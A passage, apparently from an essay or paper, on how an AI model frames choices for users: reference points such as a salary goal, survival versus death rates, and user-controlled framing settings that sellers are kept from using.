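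The formal results give some support to personal settings, since a user is more likely than an assistant to know her own best choice. But they also show a risk that if the worker asks the assistant to measure both offers against her $65,000 goal, the comparison could push her toward the sales job. People also set goals to motivate themselves, and a goal that helps someone work harder may not help her choose between two offers.

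A reasonable compromise is to keep the two-sided description as the default and let users change it. A user could choose her own point of comparison, ask for totals, or decide which figure comes first. If she wants only survival rates, the assistant could give only those but mention once, before a serious decision, that it can also give the death rate. The user should control the setting, and sellers should have no access to it, because a shop could use a request to avoid talk of losses to identify customers who are likely to respond to such talk.
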